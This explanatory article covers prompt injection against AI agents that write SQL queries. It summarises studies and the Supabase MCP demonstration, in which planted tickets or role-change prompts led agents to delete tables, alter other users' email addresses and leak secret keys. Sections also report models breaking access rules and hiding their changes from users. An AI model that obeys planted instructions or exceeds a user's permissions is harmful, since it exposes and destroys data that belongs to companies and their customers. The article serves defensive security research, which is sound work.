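# Database queries no one approved: how prompt injection and ambiguous requests steer AI agents, and what limits them

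## How a request becomes a query, and what counts as approval

A query-generating agent is an AI system that writes database queries from plain-language requests, runs them, and may write more after reading the results. It uses a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Businesses use these agents so that staff who cannot program can query company records. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery among the commercial platforms that already offer this, and several open-source frameworks do similar work. The person asking often sees only the answer and not the query, which may be one that nobody wanted or that the person had no right to run.

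Most of these queries are in SQL (Structured Query Language), the standard language of relational databases. These databases store records in tables, with a row for each record and a column for each kind of fact. A SELECT statement reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them, DELETE removes them, and DROP removes a whole table. The database engine runs any valid statement that the connected login has permission to run, regardless of why someone sent it.

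Suppose a company runs a support desk for the goods it sells. Its database has three tables. The customers table holds names, email addresses and sales regions. The orders table holds purchases and refunds. The tickets table holds complaints and questions exactly as customers type them into a form on the company's website, so anyone on the internet can put text into it. Support workers may read and edit only records from their own region. Managers may read and change everything, but the company wants a person to confirm any query that deletes rows or alters an order. Both groups use the same query-generating agent.

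### From request to answer

Suppose a support worker asks what the five oldest open tickets in the North region are about. A suitable query would be:

```
SELECT id, opened_on, message
FROM tickets
WHERE region = 'North' AND status = 'open'
ORDER BY opened_on
LIMIT 5;
```

*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes how frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building on language models, turn a user's question into a database query and the query's result into an answer. The framework starts from a prompt template, a block of standing instructions with gaps in it. The instructions tell the model to act as an expert in a given database product and to work through four labelled fields: question, query, result and answer. The framework fills the gaps with the user's question and the database schema, which is the list of tables and columns.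 The filled-in prompt ends after the question, and the model continues it by writing a query.

The model writes the query but does not run it. The framework extracts the query from the model's text, sends it to the database, and pastes the returned rows into the prompt under the label for results. It then sends the longer prompt back to the model, which fills in the answer. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same University of Lisbon group, explains that LangChain halts the model when it reaches the label for results. Otherwise, the model would complete all the remaining fields at once and make up the database's reply.

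By the last step, a single text contains the developer's instructions, the schema, the support worker's question, the query, and five messages from members of the public. Only labels and line breaks separate these parts. This makes prompt injection possible, where text gets a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The injection is direct if the text enters through the question, and indirect if it enters through the rows the database returns.

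### One query or many

The sequence above runs one query and stops. At the time of the Lisbon work, LangChain called this a "SQL chain" and also offered a "SQL agent" that could run several queries for harder questions. Current products such as Databricks' Genie make a similar distinction. Genie's chat mode handles quick factual lookups. Its agent mode, according to Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces*, draws up a research plan, runs several queries, learns from each result and repeats until it has enough evidence to answer.

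LangChain's current tutorial for a SQL agent has eight steps. The agent lists the tables, picks the relevant ones, fetches their schemas, writes a query, has a model check it for common mistakes, runs it, corrects it if the database reports an error, and writes the answer. Each error message goes back to the model, which tries again until a query runs without an error or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The database engine reports bad syntax and missing columns, but it raises no error if a query runs cleanly and closes the wrong tickets.

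*Learning to Retrieve* (2026), a paper on memory for such agents, gives the process a compact notation. At turn *t* the agent is in a state

*s*ₜ = (*x*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *b*ₜ),

where *x* is the original request, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of every earlier action paired with what came back from it, and *b*ₜ is the remaining budget of interactions. The agent chooses its next action on the basis of that state. The action may be to inspect the schema, run a query, ask the user for clarification or submit a final query. In a single-query system the query depends on the request and on what the developer put in the template. In an agent, every query after the first also depends on *h*, and so on whatever was stored in the rows that the agent has read. If those rows are support tickets, their authors have some influence over what the agent does next.

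A limit of one query per request removes part of this risk. Pedro and colleagues examined Na2SQL, an open-source application that runs exactly one query per prompt, and found that planted text could not trigger a further, harmful query. Planted text could still make the application give a false answer, and a user could still ask for a single harmful query. The limit also makes an agent much less useful, and the field is moving toward agents that run many queries. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, expect agents to become the main source of work for data systems. They describe agents exploring a database through a large volume of trial queries, which they call agentic speculation. At that volume, a person can hardly read each query before it runs.

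### Three tests of approval

An approved query passes three tests:

- Intent: the requester meant it.
- Permission: the data's owner permits that requester to run it.
- Confirmation: a person has confirmed it, where confirmation is required.

Permission in this sense depends on the owner's rules, which may be stricter than what the software enforces. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example that doesn't involve databases. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider who is outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and, in the same message, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its access rights cover both and nothing checks whether the insider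 belongs to that group. The software allowed the deletion even though the organisation had never permitted the insider to request it.

In a direct injection on the support desk, a worker from the North region who wants the email addresses of customers in the South words the request so that the model disregards the template's instruction to stay within the worker's region. As in the previous case, the resulting query does what the worker intended but retrieves data the worker isn't permitted to see. The Lisbon group calls an injection that leads to a harmful database query "prompt-to-SQL injection", a term that also covers indirect injections.

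In an indirect injection, the requester is a victim. Suppose an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions addressed to an AI system, and a manager then asks the agent to summarize the week's tickets. The agent reads the planted text and issues a second query that alters customer records. The manager wanted only a summary, so the query fails on intent. It may well pass on permission, though, because managers at this company are allowed to change customer records. If a support worker had asked for the summary and the planted text had targeted another region's data, the query would have failed both tests. How much an indirect injection can do within the permission rules therefore depends on whose request triggers it.

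Some unapproved queries involve no attacker. Suppose the manager asks the agent to close the old tickets from the North region. "Old" could mean opened long ago or without a recent reply, and each reading selects different rows. A request is ambiguous when it fits two or more queries with different results. If the agent goes by opening date, it closes some tickets on which a customer wrote yesterday. The manager is allowed to close those tickets, and company rules require no confirmation, so the query is permitted even though it isn't what the manager intended. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the misreading of human intent a common risk with agents, and trace it to ambiguous or poorly defined tasks. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) uses a wider category, process corruption, for unintended changes that an agent makes to a system's records.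 In its example, an agent updating users' statuses makes a change that the rules disallow, even after someone has told it not to.

In any of these cases, the query may also need confirmation. If a manager asks for the deletion of a duplicate customer record, means it and is entitled to it, the query is still unapproved if it runs without the confirmation that the company requires for deletions. Confirmation also cannot replace the other two tests. A manager who clicks "approve" on a query without understanding it has confirmed something they did not mean, and a support worker cannot authorise their own access to another region. The test applies only where the owner requires confirmation, because asking every time has a drawback. Summers and colleagues warn that having people verify every action leads to request fatigue.

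Approval is more complicated when an agent runs many queries. Wang and colleagues point out that queries which are each legitimate may together disclose something that no single one would. For example, a support worker might have the right to see various totals and averages that, in the right combination, could reveal what one customer spent. Permission then has to apply to the series as well as to each query, and conventional access controls may miss this kind of cumulative leak.

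The tests also differ in who can apply them. Only the requester knows what they meant. The database can check rights, but only those of the login that connects to it, and that login often belongs to the agent.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that holds broad rights and misuses them on behalf of someone with fewer. The name comes from Norm Hardy's paper. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it.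 Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. It could not specify which it was using for a given file. Checking file names could not fix this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give one they already had.

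A query-generating agent is in the compiler's position when it connects through a service account, a shared database login that the agent uses for every user. On the support desk, this login needs managers' permissions because managers use the agent too. When a support worker asks for another region's customers, the database receives the request from the service account and allows it. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch, a connection with broader privileges than the current user, among the weaknesses that data agents introduce. It also makes the audit logs less reliable as evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate notes of a similar case that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in the logs, which delays detection.

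MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, sets three conditions for a confused deputy to count as a vulnerability. The intermediary must have different access from the requester, the requester must be unable to make the request directly, and the requester must be able to get the intermediary to forward something it was not meant to forward. A support desk with a service account meets all three. MITRE's remedy is to keep the identity of whoever started the transaction and pass it through to the target, so that the target can check the request against that person's rights. Some products take a similar approach. Microsoft states that its Fabric data agent uses the asking user's credentials to look up a data source's structure and keeps its connections read-only.

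Passing on the user's identity deals well with the support worker who reaches into another region. It helps much less with the planted ticket, because the user there is a manager whose rights cover the harmful query. The agent is carrying out the wishes of the outsider who wrote the ticket, and that person has no login for the agent to pass on. A stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, would cover this case too. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that has read tickets from the public could then do only what the public may do. Taken literally, though, the rule would also stop the manager's agent from reading a ticket and then looking up the related order, which is ordinary support work.

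### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is a much older problem than prompt injection, and it has a known fix. It happens when a program builds a query by adding a visitor's input to a partly written SQL statement. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the example of a program that looks up an account balance by customer name and appends whatever is entered in the name field. If a visitor enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs a different command from the one the developer intended.

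The fix is the prepared statement, also called a parameterised query. The developer defines the whole SQL command first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name in separately. The engine treats whatever arrives in the placeholder as a value to compare with the names in the table, not as part of the command. An injected fragment of SQL is compared like any other name and matches no one, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

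Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and drew the parallel with SQL injection. Willison had been generating SQL from plain-language questions by putting the table schema into the prompt. He hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, in which a model would accept instructions through one channel and data through another. But he also reported in the same post that a GPT-3 model with separate fields for instructions and input was still open to injection through the input field. In April 2023 Willison added that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

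In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He observes that a database engine carries out instructions but stores data or uses it in a query. Prepared statements enforce this existing difference. A language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the fragments into which it divides text, and predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which passages are data, or run a detector over incoming text, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

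The argument shows that nobody can offer the guarantee that a prepared statement gives. How often attacks succeed is a separate question, which depends on the model and has to be measured. Because that guarantee is missing, David C advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", assume that an attacker who gets text into it can use any tool connected to it, and limit the damage with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

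David C presents the confused deputy as an alternative to thinking of prompt injection as code injection. The two ideas overlap, though. MITRE remarks that most attacks, including SQL injection, could be described as confused deputy problems, since the vulnerable program already has the authority and the attacker gets it to do something unexpected. Prompt injection and SQL injection differ in whether the weakness can be fixed, and for SQL injection the fix was to change how programmers write queries. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves, and a decade of breaches followed before better defaults took hold. David C now considers the flaw rare in websites, while OWASP still describes it as very common, but they agree on the remedy.

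Prepared statements don't protect the last step, where the agent sends its query to the database, because they protect a command that a developer wrote beforehand, and here the model writes the command. A developer can instead write fixed commands and let the model choose among them and fill in the values. Summers and colleagues object that this requires developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need, and that agents are attractive largely because they make such predictions unnecessary.

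Even a perfect barrier between data and instructions would help mainly with indirect injection. An agent must treat the user's request as an instruction to be of any use, so the barrier could not be used to determine which of a support worker's requests the company permits. It also would not help the manager with the old tickets, who was entitled to give the instruction but whose wording fitted two different queries.

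## Instructions typed by the user

The easiest way to implement the support desk's regional rule is to add a sentence to the prompt template telling the model to limit every query to the worker's region. The service account can still read every row, so only that sentence keeps a worker from seeing other regions' customer records, and the worker's own text goes into the same prompt.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes direct prompt injection as a conflict of this kind. An authenticated user asks for something the developer's instructions rule out, and explicitly tells the agent to put the user's commands first. The user types this into the box meant for questions, so how the text arrives gives no sign of an attack.

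### SQL hidden in a question

The earliest tests used questions that contained pieces of SQL. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, asked about a small table of fictional wizards and put a fragment of SQL where a name belonged. The systems tended to copy names from the question into the query, so the fragment became a working command. Six commercial applications, including ChatGPT and Baidu's dialogue platform BAIDU-UNIT, produced harmful SQL in this way.

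Five of the six only translated questions into queries, which the researchers ran on their own server. Baidu's platform also ran the queries. Its database was read-only, which hindered tampering, and the platform withheld answers that contained details such as the database username. It also seemed to strip suspicious symbols from questions, but it exempted text that matched a cell in the customer's table, so the researchers uploaded a table with the fragment already in a cell. They then recovered the username through a series of guesses, because the platform answered differently when a guess was right. A deliberately slow query disabled one of the platform's servers.

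Peng and colleagues also planted backdoors in four open-source models by adding malicious examples to their training data. All 60 test inputs containing a trigger sentence produced the planted command, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most one percentage point. An ordinary user can't do this because it requires control over the model's training.

### The job board experiment

Later models could write SQL from almost any plain-language instruction, so an attacker no longer had to supply code. The main study of what this allows is *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025). The Lisbon group built a small job marketplace with a chatbot. One table held users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another held job advertisements. The chatbot's database login gave it access to every table and let it run any type of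 statement, so only the prompt could limit its queries.

The attacker in this study can use the chatbot and the site's forms through a web browser but has not seen the source code or the database schema. The group found that such an attacker could first get the chatbot to reveal its tables and columns, which neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex prevented. The attacker could then choose a target query and try different wordings, adjusting them to the chatbot's replies until one worked.

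The group selected seven representative attacks and ran each 20 times on a version of GPT-3.5, with the model's randomness turned down to the minimum. Where possible they tested both LangChain's single-query SQL chain and its multi-query SQL agent. These were the success rates:

| Attack | Rule in the prompt | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | None | 100% | 100% |
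| Read out a whole table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Change the database despite a ban | No changes to the database | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Only the asker's own records | 100% | 100% |
| Stored text falsifies an answer | Restricted prompt | 100% | 60% |
| Stored text triggers further queries | Restricted prompt | Not applicable | 100% |

With LangChain's default prompt, a user could attack the database simply by asking the chatbot to show a table's contents or delete the table. The chatbot then wrote and ran the query.

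The group then added a rule against any statement that modifies the database. Bluntly telling the model to disregard the rule failed, but the attack succeeded once the user told it to act as a database assistant with no restrictions. In a later magazine article, Pedro and colleagues explain that the user's message in such attacks also imitates the template's labelled fields and includes an invented record of the forbidden command having already run. The model tends to stay consistent with the text before it, so it writes the command again, this time where the framework takes its query from.

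The rule on reading was more elaborate. The application inserted the logged-in user's ID number into the prompt and told the model to return only that person's records. This stopped some attacks, but it failed when a user claimed to be someone else. The application had the user's real ID but relied on the model to enforce the restriction, and the prompt then contained two conflicting statements about the user's identity. Pedro and colleagues accept that a developer could write tighter rules, but they know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every possible input.

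The last two attacks in the table used text that an outsider had stored in a job advertisement, which the agent read while serving someone else. One was meant to make the agent tell users that there were no jobs. It failed in 40% of runs, in which the agent either left the planted advertisement out of its answer or listed it with the others. The other attack made the agent change a different user's email address, which would let the attacker take over the account through password recovery. The agent then answered the original question as though nothing had happened.

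A rate of 100% here means that a finished attack worked every time the group repeated it, not that every attempt to write one succeeded. The group also collected 361 attack prompts aimed at the job board, and only 75 of them, about one in five, achieved any of the four attacks on restricted prompts. An attacker might therefore fail several times before finding a wording that works reliably. With only 20 runs, a perfect score is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about 86%.

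### Other models and real applications

The group repeated the four attacks on restricted prompts with seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the SQL agent, but the direct attacks on the SQL chain worked against both. Every attack worked against the other five, though one only partly succeeded on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The planted text changed the victim's email address, but the model then either mentioned the change in its answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to their recognizing an attack.

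GPT-4 was the hardest model to manipulate and required more complex prompts. In the magazine article, Pedro and colleagues call this resistance incidental and advise against relying on it, because a determined attacker still succeeded.

The group tested whether the problem went beyond their own test site by installing five open-source applications from GitHub on isolated local systems. They hired two security analysts, who practised on the job board and then had up to three hours with each application. Not every attack applied to every application, which left 23 scenarios across the applications and models. The analysts succeeded in 22. They failed at a multi-step attack through stored text on an application that kept crashing for unrelated reasons.

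The analysts didn't test the attack on reading restrictions, because none of the five applications had a prompt rule about who could see which data. Anyone who could use the chatbot could ask for whatever its login could read.

The researchers also tried to automate the attacks by training a small open model, Mistral 7B, on their collection of attack prompts and giving it up to 40 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 scenarios. With GPT-3.5 it succeeded in nine of 11, but with GPT-4 in only two of 12. It also did better with direct attacks, succeeding in six of eight, than with attacks through stored text, succeeding in five of 15. The model fell well short of the analysts' standard, but nobody had to think up each prompt.

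Two of the applications had designs that blocked whole classes of attack. Dataherald's code rejects write queries, so neither a user nor planted text could make it change data, whatever query the model wrote. Na2SQL allows only one query per request, which ruled out the multi-step attack. Both remained vulnerable to stored text that falsified an answer, and neither restricts what a user may read. Some applications also cut off long query results, which made attacks through stored text harder but did not prevent them. The group later built a query filter and a query rewriter for LangChain, both of which also work outside the model.

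Pedro and colleagues say that public reports of attackers destroying a customer database in this way are rare. They suspect this is partly because disclosure is limited and these systems are new. They cite three entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws that concern frameworks of this kind. Vulnerability databases also list supposedly read-only SQL tools that could change data.

### What newer models refuse

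The models in the Lisbon study all date from 2023, so the success rates are no guide to how often the same prompts would work on a current model.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried techniques similar to the Lisbon group's and had no success with the newer models in their study. Simple instructions to ignore earlier ones no longer reliably changed what those models did. They do not report how many attempts they made, and they did not try to refine the prompts because their study had a different focus. Their result shows that well-known wordings have stopped working, but not what an analyst with three hours per application would find.

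The attacks they did measure, in April 2026, used web requests instead of SQL. Their test application, TicketOracle, has an assistant that answers questions about concerts and can fetch any web address. The assistant runs on a server that also hosts an administrative interface, which accepts requests only from that server. The assistant can therefore reach the interface, but outsiders can't. As with the support desk, the agent has access that the user lacks.

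The researchers tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each. When the prompt contained no restrictions, a request to delete records succeeded every time on five models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Llama also carried out the other three attacks every time. Gemini disclosed user records in seven of ten attempts, but refused to probe the server for running services or to make a deletion that returned no visible reply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack, even without restrictions in the prompt.

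A newer model is not necessarily safer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a recent flagship, deleted records as readily as Llama did. The ten attempts were in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the request was repeated.

The researchers then added a prompt rule that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. With this rule, all seven models withstood all four direct attacks, a much better result than the Lisbon group obtained with prompt rules. This suggests that a precise list is easier for a model to follow than a general prohibition, although the researchers tested only a fixed set of attacks.

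The rule was less dependable against an instruction planted in a concert review. With the rule added, GPT-oss went from following the planted instruction in five of ten attempts to none, but Llama went from six to ten. The planted text in the version with the rule also included a claim that the list of permitted addresses had changed, so Llama's increase may be due to that wording rather than the rule. The other five models never followed the planted instruction in either version. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that a prompt rule is a useful guardrail but should not be the final security boundary, because its strength depends on a model that the application's developer doesn't control.

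### When nobody is attacking

Models also break access rules when users aren't trying to get around them. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave each model a question, a database schema, the user's role, and a list of the tables, columns and operations open to that role. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The questions came from three established benchmarks, Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, and contained no attacks. A language model proposed the roles, and at least three of four human experts had to approve each set.

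The table gives the percentage of all requests in which the model broke the rules:

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coder version | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

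Snowflake-R1-7b, a model specialised for writing SQL, is about as accurate as GPT-5 on Spider and BIRD when there are no access rules, but it hardly ever refuses a request. Violation rates are higher on LiveSQLBench partly because the roles rule out 76% of its requests, compared with 47% for Spider. Violations also became more frequent as questions grew harder and drew on more tables.

These figures overstate how much data would leak. Fei and colleagues count a violation whenever a model should have refused and wrote a query instead, even if the query used only permitted columns. In their detailed breakdown for BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in roughly 1,530 questions. About 126 of those queries used only permitted columns and answered a different question from the one the user asked. About 69, or between 4% and 5% of all requests, included columns that the role was not allowed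 to see. At that rate, a company that handles thousands of requests a day would still see many such queries.

Leaving forbidden columns out of the schema that the model sees helped several weaker models but raised GPT-5-mini's violation rate from 12.7% to 26.8%. With those columns hidden, GPT-5-mini more often answered from the remaining columns when it should have refused. It also correctly guessed the names of hidden columns about twice as often as it had misused visible ones. Extra training on examples of correct refusals cut one model's violations on Spider from about 50% to 6%, but the model then refused permitted requests so often that these wrong refusals made up 20% of the total.

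The main benchmark covers rules about columns and operations, but the support desk's regional rule is about rows, so these rates don't apply directly to it.

A rule may also weaken as a conversation goes on. Wang and colleagues tested sessions where a user makes many innocent requests before a forbidden one, so that the accumulated results crowd out the policy. This worked in 12% of attempts on an open-source agent running either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and in 24% on Google's BigQuery agent. It never worked on Databricks' product, which often cited its policy when it refused other attacks of this kind.

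How much these failures matter depends on whether the database blocks the query. Fei and colleagues assume that the database enforces the same rules as the prompt, so a forbidden query returns an error and the user gets no answer. On the Lisbon job board, the chatbot's login had every permission, so the same query would have returned the data.

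## Instructions hidden in the data the agent reads

An honest user can also set off an attack, if an outsider has planted instructions in a record. On the support desk, this kind of indirect injection is a loop with four steps:

1. An outsider fills in the form on the company's website, and the form saves the text as a row in the tickets table.
2. A manager asks the agent an ordinary question, such as what this week's complaints are about.
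3. The agent runs a suitable query, and the framework pastes the returned rows into the model's prompt, the outsider's among them.
4. The model takes the outsider's text for an instruction and writes a further query that serves the outsider.

The first three steps break no rules. The form is meant to accept text from strangers, and the query in the third step is the one the manager wanted.

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker, an outside data contributor and a malicious employee. The two could work together, but most of the attacks in the study don't require it, because an innocent employee's ordinary question is enough to trigger what the contributor planted. Neither attacker can change the model, the application's code, its policies or the database software. The outsider doesn't need to be present during the attack, because a planted ticket stays in the table. Its author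 can't choose who will ask about it, but someone with broad rights may eventually do so.

### Where planted text can sit

Wang and colleagues argue that a database is a harder place to spot such text than a document or a web page. Tables are large, they mix data from many contributors, and a row seldom shows an agent how far to trust whoever wrote it. Planted text can sit in several places:

- Cells. Any column that holds free text will do. In one of the study's examples, an outsider has written a note beside an accounting adjustment, and the note also asks for the full list of customer contacts. An agent reconciling the quarter's figures reads the note and includes the list in its answer.
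- Column comments and other metadata. Database designers attach short descriptions to columns to explain what they hold. An agent may read these with the schema, before it has looked at a single row.
- Tickets, reviews and advertisements. These are cells too, but the public can write them directly. The Lisbon group's job advertisements and TicketOracle's concert reviews both belong here.
- Uploaded files. An agent may read a spreadsheet, a log or a policy document alongside the database. It may also convert a file into a table, and later users then meet the planted text as ordinary company data.

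Besides plain-language commands, the planted text can be a fragment of SQL that the model copies into its next query, a false statement about what the current user may see, or other false information. In another of the study's examples, a column comment contains an instruction to use revenue figures as stored, while a planted file contains one to multiply them by 1.5. The agent has no rule about which source takes precedence, and it follows the file and reports inflated revenue.

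Some planted data contains no instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that a few skewed values in a column used to join two tables can make a query require orders of magnitude more resources to run. This isn't prompt injection, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it.

The researchers wrote 350 attack texts covering 14 techniques, some planted in data and some typed by a user, and tested them on four open-source agents and two commercial ones. Every weakness they had identified, including the failure to check where data came from, appeared in at least three of the six systems. The most prominent was the agent's use of an unstated preference to settle a conflict between sources, as in the revenue example. The open-source agent DataInterpreter looked safer than the rest only because it often failed to connect the task to the database.

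### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025, General Analysis, an AI security company, built the best-known example of the whole loop on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for application developers. The attack went through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools, each offered by a program called an MCP server. Supabase's MCP server lets an AI assistant list tables and run SQL. The assistant in this case was the one built into the code editor Cursor.

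The database belonged to a customer support application. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* sets out who could do what:

| Party | Could read | Could write |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own tickets | Tickets and messages of their own |
| Support agent (a person) | Tickets assigned to them or their team | Replies to those tickets |
| Developer's AI assistant | Every table | Every table |

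Row-level security, a set of database rules that set which rows each login may see or change, kept customers and support agents within these limits. Neither group could open the integration_tokens table, which held secret keys for connecting to other services.

The attacker posed as a customer and submitted a support ticket containing text addressed to the AI assistant. A developer later asked the assistant to list the latest tickets. According to Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the assistant could then read the private table and insert its contents, including keys, as a new message in the same ticket, which the attacker can see.

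Row-level security did not stop this, because the assistant connected under service_role, a Supabase credential that is exempt from those rules. General Analysis described the credential as bypassing row-level security. Supabase objected that MCP bypasses nothing and that the rules stay fully enforced, but conceded that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible, since the rules worked as designed but did not apply to the login the developer had given the assistant.

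*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, adds that the human support agent could not have opened the table of keys. The planted text was therefore harmless when that person read it, but became dangerous when the AI agent read it using the login with the most access. Listing tickets did not require that much access. The survey also suggests that the company could have noticed the attack by monitoring for queries that read the table of keys, since no normal support task does so.

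The developer had asked only for a list, so both of the assistant's extra queries fail the intent test, one of the three tests of approval. Reading the table may well pass the permission test, since developers often have the right to see such keys. Publishing the keys to a customer would fail it, even though the database operation was only an insertion into a messages table.

General Analysis constructed this scenario as a demonstration, and Supabase stated in September 2025 that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data through MCP. Later accounts make this less clear. *Systematization of Knowledge* lists it as the "Supabase Incident (2025)" and describes the extraction of the keys as something that happened to a developer, and Weights & Biases writes that the injection "compromised" a support system. The demonstration shows that each step of the attack can work. It provides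 much less evidence of how often a model would obey such a ticket, and the planted text named the table to read, whose name a real outsider would have had to learn or guess.

### The lethal trifecta

A month before the demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had described the combination of features that makes this kind of theft possible. An agent is at risk if it has all three:

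- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker can get in front of the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Because no warning in the prompt is certain to work, Willison advises users who connect their own tools to avoid the combination altogether. Most people assemble it from several tools that each supply a part, but Supabase's server supplied all three parts by itself.

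An agent that can only run SQL can still have the third feature, a way to send data out. This is easy to overlook because such an agent seems to have none of the routes Willison gives as examples, which include sending a web request, loading an image and showing the user a link to click. In the demonstration, the agent leaked data by using an INSERT statement to write to a table that an outsider could read. Replies to tickets at the support desk would also be a way out if customers could see them on the website.

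A support agent is useless if it can't read tickets or look up customers, so the only feature on the list that a company can do without is the one that lets data leave. Willison reports that researchers found such attacks in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others, and that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

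For a database agent, however, closing that route solves only part of the problem, because an attack can do damage without sending the attacker any data. Summers and colleagues give an invented example in which a merchant hides an instruction in the description of a tea. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the instruction and drops the users table.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, carried out an attack with the same result. They gave a reporting MCP server, which was meant only to read data, a database credential with administrative rights. Its ordinary reporting query worked. Adversarial text in the agent's context then led the agent to choose an administrative command that deleted a table of user identifiers, names and email addresses. The Lisbon group's attack also altered data, using a stored advertisement to change another user's email address.

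Different harms therefore need different conditions:

| Harm | What the agent needs, besides exposure to untrusted text |
|---|---|
| Theft of records | Access to private data and a way to send it out |
| Deleted or altered records | Permission to write |
| False answers | Nothing more |

The trifecta is a test for the first row only. A company that hides ticket replies from customers and cuts the agent off from the internet may have blocked every way for data to leak, but instructions planted in a ticket could still make the agent delete the company's orders.

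Permission to write is also common. Ma and colleagues examined the public code of 254 MCP servers for SQL databases and compared the rights specified in the set-up instructions with the operations in the code. In 207 (81.5%), the instructions specified a broader class of rights than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven explicitly specified root, superuser or all privileges, although the code for 31 of those contained only statements that read or insert rows. Anyone who follows the instructions will grant the rights they specify, but a careful administrator may grant fewer. A server that accepts any query at run time may also use more rights than its code shows.

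A read-only login is a stronger measure than only blocking the route by which data leaves, because it stops the agent from destroying records as well as from copying private data into a table that an outsider can see. It doesn't block routes through other systems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes attacks in which the agent picks up the instruction in one system, finds the data in a second and sends it out through a third. A product manager's agent might be connected to two issue trackers, email, customer support and a data warehouse. If the warehouse were read-only, the agent couldn't change its contents, but it could still read them and put them in an email.

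### Supabase's response

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* replied to General Analysis in September 2025. Its author at first disputed how General Analysis had set up the server, but then accepted that many people who build software with AI assistants have no separate test database and develop on the live one. Supabase also argued that the weakness comes from how language models use tools and is not specific to its product or to MCP. The Lisbon group's results, which did not involve MCP, are consistent with that argument.

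The company repeated Willison's three conditions but changed them in its "technical" restatement. It listed a model that can interpret natural language, the ability to call tools autonomously, and access to private data. This version omits untrusted content and a way to send data out. Almost every query-generating agent that handles private data would meet it, so it doesn't help a designer decide what to remove.

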